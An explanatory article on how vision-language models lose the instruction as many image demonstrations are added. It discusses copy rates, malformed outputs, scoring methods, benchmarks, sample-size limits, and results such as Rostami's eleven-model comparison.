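# How multimodal models lose the instruction in long, many-shot inputs

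## What does it mean to lose the instruction?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Many early models handled one picture and one question at a time. Current ones accept hundreds of images in a single input, with text in between, and people use this capacity for worked examples, long documents or the record of an earlier conversation. As the input grows, the output of some models stops depending on the request. These models repeat an answer from earlier in the input, respond about the wrong picture, or produce text unrelated to the question.

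*In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (Rostami, 2026) describes a case that can illustrate losing the instruction. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model from Alibaba, was asked to sort pictures into four categories. With no examples, it labelled a photograph of a cat "cat" and a drawing of a square "square". When eight correctly labelled pictures preceded each query, it labelled the cat "bird" and the square "circle", which was the label on the last example before the square. Two smaller models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and SmolVLM-500M, failed differently. As the number of examples grew, most of their outputs no longer matched any of the four permitted labels.

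A model loses the instruction when its output no longer depends on it, even though the instruction is still in the input, word for word.

### How a model reads pictures and text together

*Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes the usual design, which has three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into a grid of small patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. A connector, often a small neural network, converts those vectors into visual tokens, which have the same form as the language model's representations of words. The language model then receives visual tokens and text tokens (words or pieces of words) as one sequence and repeatedly predicts the next text token until the answer is complete. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that this is ordinary language modelling in which some tokens in the sequence come from images but the model generates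 only text.

Once the images are in the sequence, the language model gets no separate signal showing which one the question is about. Qwen2-VL puts the same pair of markers around every image. The query image differs from the example images only in its position and the text around it. Some models use a different design. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, for instance, feeds image features in through additional attention layers, and it shows similar failures in Rostami's tests.

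The connector largely decides how many tokens an image costs. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compares three designs. The connector in Idefics2 compresses each image to a fixed length, the one in LLaVA keeps one token per patch, and the one in Qwen2.5-VL merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one token. The arithmetic for the merging design is simple. *Qwen2-VL* (2024) works it through for an image of 224 by 224 pixels: patches 14 pixels wide give a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches, which merge into 64 tokens, and the two markers bring the total to 66. For an image of height $H$ and width $W$ in pixels, the number of visual tokens without markers is

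$$v = \frac{H \times W}{14 \times 14 \times 4}.$$

Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of tokens it takes. According to *VTCBench* (2025), an 896 × 896 pixel image takes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in the newer Qwen3-VL, which uses larger patches. *ERASE* (2026) puts a 4K image at around 16,000 tokens.

These visual and textual tokens all count toward the context window, the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once. An input that fits the window may still be longer than any the model saw in training. For example, LLaVA-Next had a training length of 2,048 tokens but accepts 4,096.

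### Learning from examples in the input

Developers can adapt a model to a new job by training it further, which changes its weights. In-context learning avoids that. The user puts worked examples in the input, and the model picks up the task from them while its weights stay as they were. Each worked example is a demonstration, or "shot", and $K$ is the number of demonstrations. Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024), in *VL-ICL Bench*, define the setting as one in which the model estimates

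$$p_\theta(y^* \mid x^*, I, S),$$

the probability of an answer $y^*$ given the query $x^*$, an instruction $I$ and a set of demonstrations $S$, with the weights $\theta$ fixed. Taking $S$ away leaves the zero-shot case, where the model has only the instruction and whatever it learned in training.

For the shape-sorting task in the illustration, a typical layout would be:

```
Instruction:      Name the shape in the last picture. Use one word.
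Demonstration 1:  [picture of a triangle]   triangle
Demonstration 2:  [picture of a square]     square
...
Demonstration K:  [picture of a circle]     circle
Query:            [picture of a square]     ?
```

Real prompts differ in where they place the instruction. Zong and colleagues open with a task description and attach a question to every image. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Jiang, Irvin and colleagues, 2024) uses no opening statement for image classification. It repeats the question and the list of choices with every demonstration, and gives a template for the answer only after the query. The template requires a choice and a confidence score, but the demonstrations contain only a choice, so a model that imitated them exactly would break the format rule. Even a carefully built prompt can therefore contain examples that conflict with its instruction.

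The instruction $I$ is also optional in the definition. In one *VL-ICL Bench* task, the model sees pictures of sums such as "1 ? 3 = 4" and has to work out that the question mark stands for addition. In another, the demonstrations attach invented names like "dax" to categories of object. Arbitrary words used in place of the natural class names are called remapped labels, and the model can learn them only from the demonstrations. A model that ignores the demonstrations has lost the task, just as it would have by ignoring a written instruction.

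### Why the number of examples is not the length of the input

A many-shot input contains tens to thousands of demonstrations, but researchers set different minimums. Jiang and colleagues call anything under 100 examples few-shot and go up to almost 2,000. Rostami uses "many-shot" for a series that ends at $K = 64$, reasoning that each image expands into hundreds or thousands of tokens. Whether an image takes that many tokens depends on the model and the image's size.

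The $K$ demonstrations take up $K(v + a)$ tokens, where $v$ is the number of visual tokens per image and $a$ is the number of text tokens per demonstration. The table counts only the image tokens. Its last column treats a 128K window as 131,072 tokens.

| Visual tokens per image | $K = 8$ | $K = 64$ | $K = 500$ | Images that fill a 128K window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 8,000 | 8,192 |
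| 500 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 250,000 | 262 |
| 1,500 | 12,000 | 96,000 | 750,000 | 87 |

These rows are close to real cases. LLaVA-Next uses 576 tokens per image, so eight demonstrations already overflow its 4,096-token window, as Zong and colleagues point out. The top row matches the 112-by-112-pixel images in Rostami's experiments, which take 16 tokens each under the Qwen2-VL formula, or 18 with the markers.

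Rostami reports that the longest prompts at $K = 64$ exceed 100,000 tokens, or more than 1,500 tokens per demonstration. This can hardly be true of Qwen2-VL-2B, which would use only about 1,200 image tokens for 64 demonstrations and a query, roughly as much as two pages of text, unless something enlarged the pictures first. The large figure presumably comes from models that use far more tokens per picture. So the model that called a square "circle" after eight examples probably had a short input, and "many examples" and "long input" may be separate sources of trouble.

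Comparisons between benchmarks have the same problem. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) object in *MMLONGBENCH* that several earlier tests reported context length as the number of images. They count text and visual tokens together and provide every test item at five fixed lengths, from 8K to 128K tokens. In their classification tasks, the longest setting holds about 500 images, or about 260 tokens per demonstration. By contrast, when each image takes only 16 tokens and the prompt repeats a question and a list of dozens of categories with it, most of the input is text.

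### What fills a long input, and which instructions apply

An answer should depend on the demonstrations in the input but not on distractors, which are images or passages the query does not need. Wang and colleagues build many of their long inputs out of distractors. One task uses a question about a building or other named entity in a photograph and mixes the passage containing the answer with Wikipedia passages that do not contain it. Another puts a picture of a target object in an album of unrelated pictures. The failure to look for in these tasks is an answer drawn from the distractors, since there are no demonstration labels for the model to copy.

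A third kind of material is the history of a dialogue or of an agent, a model that works through a task in steps by calling tools and receiving results such as screenshots. The model must still follow some parts of a history, but other parts are out of date. The history also contains the model's own earlier outputs, including its mistakes. Zong and colleagues distinguish in-context learning from multi-turn conversations and sequences of video frames, which they note some researchers also call "in-context", because these inputs contain no set of question-and-answer pairs to learn from. The format of an input does not always show which kind of material it contains. LLaVA-OneVision's software requires a multi-turn template, so Rostami had to present the demonstrations to those models as turns in a conversation.

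Instructions also differ in how long they apply. A task instruction states what to do with the present query, such as "name the shape in the last picture". A standing instruction is meant to hold for the whole input or session, such as "answer in one word" or "never identify a private person in a photograph". People often write a standing instruction once, at the start, so each later image or turn adds tokens between it and the model's answer. A task instruction can sit next to the query however long the input is.

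A model can follow a format rule while failing at the task. In the opening case, Qwen2-VL-2B kept giving single, permitted labels, as a format rule would require, but the labels stopped fitting the pictures. The correct format is weaker evidence that the model followed the rule than it seems, because all eight demonstrations had shown answers in that form. A model that only continued the pattern would produce the same kind of labels without using the rule.

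### The possible outcomes

Suppose the query shows a square and the last demonstration showed a circle with its correct label. The output then falls into one of these classes.

| Outcome | Example | Does it count as losing the instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "square" | No |
| Well-formed wrong answer | "triangle" | Only if errors of perception and knowledge are unlikely |
| Copied answer | "circle", the most recent label | Yes, when it recurs across queries |
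| Answer to the wrong item | a description of an earlier picture | Yes |
| Irrelevant or repetitive text | a remark about the weather, or one word over and over | Yes |
| Refusal | a statement that the model will not answer | Not by itself |

A copied answer is a well-formed wrong answer taken from a demonstration, and a single output seldom reveals that it was copied. With four equally common categories, a model that sorted every picture correctly would still match the most recent label about a quarter of the time, because the query would belong to the same category that often. Here, copying shows up only as a match rate above that level. It can also be hard to distinguish from answering about the wrong picture. If the last demonstration is a circle labelled "circle", the model would give the same output whether it repeated the label or described that picture. Telling the two apart would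 require a demonstration with a deliberately wrong label.

Plain wrong answers are the hardest to attribute to a lost instruction, because the model may instead have failed to make out a small picture or never learned to tell two species apart. One way to check is to give the same model the same query without the added material. Qwen2-VL-2B passed that check on the cat and the square, so it could see them and knew their names. The check is less decisive on open questions. Rostami found that the same model read a brand name as "Coca Cola" with no demonstrations and as "koko's" after eight, and classes this with the other cases as a failure of judgement. But "koko's" looks like a poor reading of the right word. The extra images may have made the model worse at reading text while it still answered the question it was given. Wang and colleagues also name text recognition as one of the bottlenecks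 in long inputs, which makes this explanation more plausible. In another of Rostami's examples, the related model Qwen2.5-VL-3B turned the book title "Revoltez-vous!" into "Harry Potter". That is much harder to explain as misreading, though it could be a guess from what the model knows about books.

An output is malformed if it cannot be read as any permitted answer, and irrelevant text is only one kind of malformed output. In the arbitrary-label tests, Rostami had to give the commercial models a stricter prompt because they tended to answer with a description when the test required one word. Zong and colleagues describe a dataset in which the correct answer to some questions is "Unanswerable". A model that responds "I don't know" to one of these questions has understood it but still fails the string match. The high share of unreadable outputs from LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and SmolVLM-500M therefore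 shows that these models stopped giving permitted labels, but not how much of their text was off the subject.

A refusal at least responds to the request, and it may come from safety training, a badly worded question or real uncertainty. Refusals can be missing from published accuracy figures. Jiang and colleagues reran a query whenever the model abstained until it gave an answer, though they say abstentions were rare, and they marked unparseable outputs as wrong. The difference between a refusal and irrelevant text matters more when the request is harmful, because both leave the harmful task undone but only the refusal shows that a safeguard is working.

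## How are these failures measured?

Accuracy, the share of queries a model answers correctly, can show that performance fell as the input grew, but not that the model lost its instruction. A copied label, a misread picture and an off-topic reply all count equally as errors.

Suppose two models each sort 100 pictures into four shapes, with 25 pictures of each shape. With no demonstrations, both get 94 right. With eight correctly labelled demonstrations before each query, both get 40 right. In 25 cases, the last demonstration happens to show the same shape as the query, so repeating its label gives the correct answer.

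| Outcome at $K = 8$ (invented figures) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, same as the last label | 22 | 10 |
| Correct, different from the last label | 18 | 30 |
| Wrong, same as the last label | 45 | 2 |
| Wrong, another permitted label | 15 | 3 |
| Malformed | 0 | 55 |
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Model A always gives a permitted label but usually picks the wrong one, and three-quarters of its mistakes repeat the last label. Model B mostly stops giving labels. When it does give one, it is right 40 times out of 45, so it can apparently still tell the shapes apart, unless it answered only the easy queries.

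### Counting malformed outputs

The share of malformed outputs, or malformed fraction, is 0 for Model A and 0.55 for Model B. Rostami reports it alongside accuracy, but its meaning depends on how the outputs are scored. In those tests, the model could generate only about as much text as a label needs, and a program then searched that text for a permitted label. A model that began "The picture shows a" might reach the length limit before writing "square". The malformed fraction would then include both correct answers in the wrong form and text unrelated to the question, so someone has to read a sample of the malformed outputs to tell the two apart.

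Partial credit brings its own problems. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, work through a case where the correct label is "positive" and the model writes "the movie review is positive." Exact match, which requires the whole output to equal the label, gives 0. Their main measure, token F1, combines precision (the share of the output's words that belong to the answer) with recall (the share of the answer's words that appear in the output). The scorer drops "the", which leaves four words, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1 and

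$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 1}{0.25 + 1} = 0.4.$$

By the same formula "not positive" would get 0.67, more than the correct sentence.

The scoring method can affect whether demonstrations seem to help. Zong and colleagues tested six models on two question-answering datasets and one captioning dataset, first with the standard automatic scoring and then with a language model that judged meaning or caption quality. With the language model as scorer, zero-shot scores rose and the modest gains from added demonstrations almost disappeared, because the demonstrations had mostly taught the models each dataset's preferred wording. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (Xiao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in general benchmarks, where an answer with the right content can score zero because it breaks a format rule that the question only implied.

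### The copy rate

For $n$ queries, let $\hat{y}_i$ be the model's answer to query $i$ and $\ell_i$ the label of the last demonstration before it. The copy rate is

$$r(K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = \ell_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Model A's copy rate is (22 + 45)/100 = 0.67, against 0.25 for a model that sorted every picture correctly. Model B's is only 0.12, because malformed outputs cannot match a label. Among its 45 readable answers the rate is 0.27, about what correct sorting would produce. A sharper version uses only the 75 queries for which the last label is wrong. A perfect model would score 0 on it, Model B scores 0.03 and Model A scores 0.60.

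Copying also limits accuracy. With $C$ equally common categories, a copied answer can be right in at most $1/C$ of the cases, so accuracy cannot exceed $(1 - r) + 1/C$. After a single demonstration, Rostami found a copy rate of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.43 for Qwen2-VL-2B. The ceiling for that copy rate is 0.42, so copying could account for the entire loss. In the same data, the copy rate is 0 at $K = 0$ because there is no last demonstration to copy. Increases should therefore be measured from 0.25, the rate expected by chance with four categories, rather than from 0.

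The measure uses only the prompts and the model's outputs, so it can be computed without knowing the correct answers. However, it does not detect when a model repeats the first label or the most frequent one.

### True, shuffled and remapped labels

When a model correctly labels a cat "cat", it may have used the demonstrations or already known the word. Rostami separates these explanations by running the same pictures with three sets of labels: true labels, which are the ordinary class names; shuffled labels, which are the same names reassigned at random among the demonstrations; and remapped labels, such as "blorp" for every cat.

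When labels are shuffled, the scorer still counts the true name as correct, so a model that learns from the image-label pairs should do worse, while a model that ignores them should score about the same. Similar scores under true and shuffled labels have two possible explanations, which the copy rate distinguishes. If both scores are high, the model is answering from what it learned in training. If both are near chance, it may be copying the last label, which is right about a quarter of the time in either condition.

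| True labels | Shuffled labels | Remapped labels | Other sign | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Near chance | Copy rate near 0.25 | Answers from training, ignores the demonstrated labels |
| High | Clearly lower | Well above chance | Copy rate near 0.25 | Learns from the image-label pairs |
| Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | High copy rate | Repeats the last label |
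| Below chance | Below chance | Below chance | High malformed fraction | Has stopped giving permitted answers |
| Falls as $K$ grows | Not decisive | Rises as $K$ grows | | Can learn new words, but demonstrations disrupt the familiar ones |

High accuracy with shuffled labels can be correct behavior. If the prompt says "name the shape in the last picture", a model that ignores the false labels is following the instruction. It has lost the task only if the demonstrations alone defined it. Shuffling is also a fairly mild disturbance. With eight demonstrations, two per category, randomly reassigning the labels leaves two correct on average, and the rest follow no consistent rule that a model could learn.

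Shuffled labels help separate copying from answering about the wrong picture. If the last demonstration shows a circle labelled "triangle" and the query shows a square, answering "triangle" indicates that the model copied the label, and answering "circle" indicates that it answered about the demonstration's picture.

These tests change the demonstrations. Shiono and colleagues instead test a written instruction directly by putting the label mapping in it, following an earlier method for language models. The prompt tells the model what to output for a positive and for a negative film review. The outputs are "positive" and "negative" in the natural version, "foo" and "bar" in the neutral version, and "negative" and "positive" in the unnatural version. A capable model that ignores the instruction would do well on the natural version and get nearly everything wrong on the unnatural one. The method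 uses nine text classification datasets, so it tests the language side of a vision-language model and would need images to test long visual inputs.

### Robustness and learning

Rostami condenses the accuracy curves into two numbers. Robustness is the change in true-label accuracy from no demonstrations to the largest number tested, and learning is the same change with remapped labels:

$$\text{Rob} = A^{\text{true}}(K_{\max}) - A^{\text{true}}(0), \qquad \text{Lrn} = A^{\text{remap}}(K_{\max}) - A^{\text{remap}}(0).$$

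Models A and B both have a robustness of 0.40 − 0.94 = −0.54. A model whose remapped accuracy rises from 0.25 to 0.85 has a learning score of 0.60. Robustness alone does not predict this score, because a model can keep its old ability without learning anything new.

Robustness and the learning score both depend on the model's accuracy without demonstrations. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B scored 0.16 on clothing pictures with and without demonstrations, so its robustness is zero even though it was below chance both times. Remapped accuracy at $K = 0$ should be near chance, about 0.25, because the words mean nothing yet, but measured values ranged from 0.08 to 0.50. Llama-3.2-11B rose from 0.08 to 0.24 on the shapes task, which gives it a learning score of 0.16 even though it never got above chance. It makes more sense to also compare the final remapped accuracy with chance.

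Comparing only the endpoints also misses any change between them, so a curve that falls from 0.90 to 0.40 and returns to 0.90 has a robustness of zero. The largest $K$ in Rostami's main comparison is 16 for some models and 8 or 4 for others, so the same robustness score can come from very different inputs. Zong and colleagues summarise their curves by zero-shot accuracy, peak accuracy and "ICL efficiency", the normalised area between the curve and its zero-shot starting level. Peak accuracy suits someone who can choose $K$ freely, but it hides any collapse after the peak. The full curve is safer than any of these summaries because it shows the accuracy at every $K$ tested.

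### Free generation and forced choice

In free generation, the model writes an answer and the scorer tries to read it. In forced choice, the tester computes the model's probability for each permitted label and picks the most probable one. Rostami's formal definition of accuracy uses forced choice, but the experiments use free generation with string matching, a difference that matters for Model B.

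Suppose that after eight demonstrations, Model B assigns a probability of 0.90 to starting its response with a remark about the weather, 0.004 to "square" and 0.001 to each of the other three shapes. In free generation, the model talks about the weather. In forced choice, "square" is scored as the model's answer and marked correct because it is the most probable of the four shapes. Forced choice cannot reveal irrelevant output because it compares only the listed answers.

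Forced-choice scoring is still useful alongside free generation. If forced-choice accuracy stays high while free-generation accuracy falls, the model still ranks the right label above the others, and the problem is in what it writes. If both fall, the ranking has changed. The tester should also report the total probability of the permitted labels, which is 0.007 in this example, and check that labels with several tokens don't rank lower merely because their token probabilities are multiplied together.

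### Checking format rules with code

Labels work for classification, but a standing instruction such as "use no more than four sentences" needs a different test. A program can count sentences, look for a required word or check whether a file has the right structure. Epstein, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *MMMT-IF*, built dialogues about two to five images, up to 20 turns long, and inserted as many as six rules of this kind between the questions. Every rule applies to all later answers. Their score for one answer, Programmatic Instruction Following (PIF), is

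$$\text{PIF} = \frac{\text{number of rules so far that the answer obeys}}{\text{number of rules so far}}.$$

An answer that follows five of six rules scores 0.83. People who wrote answers by hand with the rules in front of them averaged 0.94, so the rules are demanding but compatible.

PIF gives partial credit, which is too generous if one broken rule makes an answer unusable. Epstein and colleagues therefore also generate four answers to each turn and count the turns on which all four follow every rule. This stricter test penalises inconsistency between answers to the same turn. A model with an independent 50% chance of full compliance on each answer would pass on only one turn in 16, while a model that always complies on half the turns and never on the rest would pass on half.

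More recent multimodal benchmarks apply code to a wider range of rules. *MM-IFEval-Pro*, from September 2026, has 1,279 test items in Chinese and English with about three constraints each, and a rule-based program checks every constraint. If item $i$ has $c_i$ constraints and the response satisfies $s_i$ of them, the benchmark score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{s_i}{c_i}.$$

A response that meets two of three constraints scores 0.67. Xiao and colleagues report an average score of 0.787 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. If every item had exactly three constraints, the model could have fully satisfied anywhere from 36% to 79% of the items, so the average gives little indication of how often a user would get everything they asked for.

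One part of the benchmark tests whether the model follows the user's request or a task printed in the image. The printed task might be to classify a restaurant review, but the user only asks the model to transcribe the text. The response passes if its edit distance from the printed text, normalised for length, is below 0.1. A response of "Negative" fails because the model did the printed task. A poor transcription also fails, so the pass rate alone does not distinguish following the wrong instruction from misreading the text.

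Code checks don't measure whether the answer is true. PIF explicitly excludes correctness, and *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) gives an example of a response that satisfied its text constraint even though the model never received the image. In *MMIFEvol*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that benchmarks often don't separate solving the task from obeying the constraints, and they split their own evaluation into three metrics. For long inputs, a tester would need at least separate scores for content and form, plus a run without the image.

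A model can also score well because it has practiced on familiar rule types. Pyatkin, Malik and Graf (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 58 new constraints and found that most language models did poorly on them, having overfit to the small set in popular tests. Testing a wider variety of constraints helps, and *VCIFBench* (2026) covers 40 types for video. But a score on short inputs doesn't show whether a model loses instructions in long ones. A more informative test applies the same rules to the same questions, first with a short input and then with a long one.

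### Using a model as the judge

A simple program can't check some instructions, such as "write in a cheerful tone", but a model judge can read the response and rate it. *MM-IFEngine* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses code for constraints that a program can count, such as word limits, because judges are imprecise about them. For subjective constraints, it generates a second response without the constraint as a control and has the judge compare the two. If the "cheerful" response is no more cheerful than the control, the instruction probably had no effect.

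Absolute ratings are less trustworthy. Epstein and colleagues had people and two model judges rate how well three commercial models of the time followed instructions, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rater | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.80 | 4.41 | 5.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 7.61 | 7.65 | 7.81 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 8.33 | 9.06 | 9.01 |
| PIF, checked by code (0 to 1) | 0.473 | 0.647 | 0.771 |

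The judges' ratings were 2.5 to 4.7 points above the human ones, and the Gemini judge hardly distinguished between the models. Epstein and colleagues also conclude that judges favour their own outputs, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for inflated ratings. GPT-4o rated itself slightly above Claude, whereas people rated Claude higher, but Gemini ranked itself last. PIF ranked the models in the same order as people did, but its correlation with human ratings across individual answers was only 0.60.

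A judge that reads the full dialogue of a long input may miss the same early rule that the tested model missed. Giving the judge only the applicable instructions, the query and the response avoids this.

### Changing one thing at a time

Adding ten irrelevant pictures between an instruction and a query makes the input longer, moves the instruction further from the answer, and increases the number of wrong pictures the model could describe. If accuracy falls, any of these changes could be the cause. Separating their effects requires comparing inputs that differ in only one of these ways.

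| Factor | What the tester changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Swaps short distractor passages for longer ones | Number of distractors, and the instruction next to the query |
| Position | Moves the instruction from the start to the end | All content and the total token count |
| Distractors | Replaces one long passage with several short ones | Total token count and position of the instruction |

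Raising $K$ also makes the input longer. A tester can hold $K$ at eight and insert unlabelled pictures until the input is as long as one with 64 demonstrations. If accuracy holds steady with the unlabelled pictures but falls with the extra demonstrations, length alone is a poor explanation for the drop.

The *MMMT-IF* dialogues show how easily several factors can change at once. Before each question, a new rule is added with probability $1 - g/6$, where $g$ is the number of rules so far, and most dialogues reach all six between turns 6 and 10. A lower score at turn 20 than at turn 1 therefore reflects more rules as well as a longer history. In a separate test, Epstein and colleagues repeated all the rules at the end of the input, and PIF rose by 20 to 27 points in each model. This strongly suggests that the models had trouble retrieving rules they were able to follow. The test does not isolate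 the effect of position, because the rules appeared twice. Moving the rules to the end instead of repeating them there would isolate it.

*MMLongCite* (2025) places the images that contain the evidence at random among distractors, so that a model cannot succeed by favouring one part of the input. This averages over position without measuring its effect. The benchmark also has few samples at each length, so small differences between lengths are unreliable.

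### What can 25 queries show?

Rostami used 25 queries for each combination of model, task and shot count in the main comparison, and 40 in the repair experiments. For an observed accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent queries, the usual approximate 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 0.44 on 25 queries means 11 correct answers, and the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.44 \times 0.56/25} \approx 0.19$. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25, which is chance on a four-way task, to 0.63.

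| Queries | Margin around 0.44 | Gap needed between two scores near 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The last column assumes separate sets of queries. With 25 pictures, the margin of error on a fall from 0.94 to 0.44 is about 0.22, so the fall is far too large to be explained by chance. The same test is too small to rank a model at 0.44 above one at 0.38, or to show that a small recovery between two shot counts is real.

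Asking the same queries with and without demonstrations helps, because the tester can count how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. But even if none improved, at least six of the 25 answers would have to change for the worse, a drop of 0.24 in accuracy, for a two-sided sign test to reach the 5% level. Rostami averages over two or three random seeds (the paper gives both numbers). Three fresh sets of 25 queries would shrink the margin from 0.19 to about 0.11. If the seeds only changed the demonstrations for the same queries, the margin would shrink less, because one unusually hard picture would count three times.

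Testing many models and shot counts makes it more likely that some drop in accuracy will appear by chance. Rostami's formal definition of collapse requires only that accuracy be lower at some larger $K$ than at a smaller one, which almost any noisy curve would satisfy. The rule for classifying the tested models is stricter, since accuracy must fall below the zero-shot score by more than the variation between seeds.

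A model that produces no malformed outputs in 25 attempts could still have a true malformed rate as high as about 11%, since at that rate the chance of seeing none is $(1 - 0.11)^{25}$, or roughly 5%. Qwen2-VL-2B produced none at any shot count. If the queries differed across shot counts, the highest plausible rate falls to a few percent.

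## What happens as examples are added?

Adding correctly labelled pictures before a query has raised accuracy by more than 30 points in some models and cut it by half or more in others. The largest gains come from big models and from tasks that a model cannot do without examples. Most of the severe losses come from small open models on tasks they could already do.

### The first many-shot results

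In 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 14 datasets, including skin photographs, chest X-rays, satellite images and pictures of molecules. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved on all but one as demonstrations were added. On EuroSAT, where the task is to identify how land seen from above is used, its accuracy rose from 36% with no demonstrations to 74% with the best-performing number. On eight datasets, it was still improving at the largest number tried.

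GPT-4o also gained, but less steadily. On many datasets its accuracy fell sharply with the first demonstrations, then climbed past the starting point. Jiang and colleagues report an average gain of 17 points for each model, but this doesn't show the dip because it uses whichever number of demonstrations worked best on each dataset. On Oxford Pets, where the model has to name one of 35 kinds of pet, GPT-4o went from 83% to 94% at its best number of demonstrations. But a line fitted to the results for all the numbers tested, starting from the zero-shot score, slopes down by 3.7 points for every tenfold increase in demonstrations. On balance, demonstrations made GPT-4o worse on this dataset, and a user who picked a number without testing it could easily have lost accuracy.

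The two open models in the main comparison, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, did not benefit from demonstrations at all.

*VL-ICL Bench* reported more mixed results in the same year. On every task, at least one model clearly improved with more demonstrations. LLaVA-OneVision-72B's accuracy rose from 0 to 99% on a task that involved naming objects with one of two invented words. But Zong and colleagues found that accuracy often rose over the first few demonstrations and then fell, and that for some models it only fell. With no demonstrations, LLaVA-Next-7B correctly read 25% of the highlighted words in photographs. Its ICL efficiency on that task was −23 points, which puts its average accuracy over the tested range below 2%.

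Demonstrations also helped with ordinary names when nothing else in the input showed which names would be marked correct. GPT-4V named objects correctly 48% of the time with no demonstrations and 90% at its peak. It presumably could already recognise most of the objects and learned from the demonstrations which names to use. Demonstrations help much less when a model already gives the expected names.

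Zong and colleagues also tried removing the written task description. Accuracy often stayed about the same, although it fell sharply in some cases, such as reading highlighted text. Many of these models were apparently inferring the task from the demonstrations instead of the instruction. That works well as long as both call for the same behaviour.

### Examples from a different dataset

In most many-shot tests, the demonstrations come from the same dataset as the query. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also tested demonstrations from a different dataset. The models were OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS2, both open, and they answered questions about pictures. The two datasets were OK-VQA, which tests general knowledge, and TextVQA, which tests reading.

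OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with more demonstrations from the same dataset as the query. It usually rose very little or not at all with demonstrations from the other dataset, even though their answers were correct and the task was still to give a short answer about a picture. Choosing demonstrations that resembled the query helped within a dataset, but random demonstrations did better across datasets.

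Huang and colleagues describe two kinds of error. Some answers had the right content in the wrong form, such as two words where the scorer expected one. The demonstrations seem to have displaced the instruction about format. In other cases, the model repeated an answer from a demonstration. The paper illustrates this copying with individual questions, so it is hard to say how much of the accuracy shortfall comes from copying.

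A second experiment gives clearer evidence that demonstrations can displace a trained behaviour. LLaVA-CoT is a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. Huang and colleagues gave it demonstrations that contained only answers, and then demonstrations that also contained reasoning in the form the model had learned. These are its scores on ScienceQA, a set of science questions:

| Demonstrations contain | $K = 1$ | $K = 2$ | $K = 4$ | $K = 8$ |
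|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 91.5% | 91.0% | 87.7% | 84.8% |
| Reasoning and answers | 92.8% | 92.0% | 91.6% | 90.5% |

Demonstrations with reasoning are longer than bare answers, yet they hurt performance less. LLaVA-CoT did worse as the number of bare answers grew, perhaps because it imitated them and skipped some of its own reasoning. VL-Rethinker-7B, another reasoning model, stayed at about 89% with bare answers at every $K$, so bare answers do not harm every reasoning model.

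### Eleven open models on easy tasks

These studies mostly show demonstrations failing to help or lowering a model's score by a few points. Rostami's August 2026 study reports much larger losses on tasks that look trivial. It covers 11 open models with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters and three four-way tasks: CIFAR photographs (CIFAR-4), pictures of clothing (Fashion-4) and computer-generated shapes. The table shows the CIFAR-4 results, from no demonstrations to the largest $K$ in the main comparison, which is 16 for the two Qwen2-VL models, 4 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and SmolVLM-500M, and 8 for most of the others. Chance accuracy is 0.25.

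| Model | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, remapped labels | Rostami's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.94 → 0.44 | 0.28 → 0.35 | Collapses, does not learn |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.92 → 0.64 | 0.28 → 0.32 | Collapses, does not learn |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.84 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.16 | Collapses, does not learn |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.84 → 0.24 | 0.28 → 0.16 | Collapses, does not learn |
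| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 0.72 → 0.04 | 0.32 → 0.16 | Collapses, does not learn |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.92 → 0.57 | 0.32 → 0.21 | Collapses, does not learn |
| SmolVLM-500M | 0.60 → 0.40 | 0.28 → 0.24 | Collapses, does not learn |
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.80 → 0.73 | 0.28 → 0.31 | Resists, does not learn |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.00 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.21 | Resists, does not learn |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.96 → 0.79 | 0.32 → 0.80 | Resists and learns |
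| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.24 → 0.61 | Resists and learns |

Rostami calls these groups regimes. SmolVLM-2B lost little on the familiar names but never learned the arbitrary ones, so someone who tested it only on familiar names might wrongly conclude that it was using the demonstrations.

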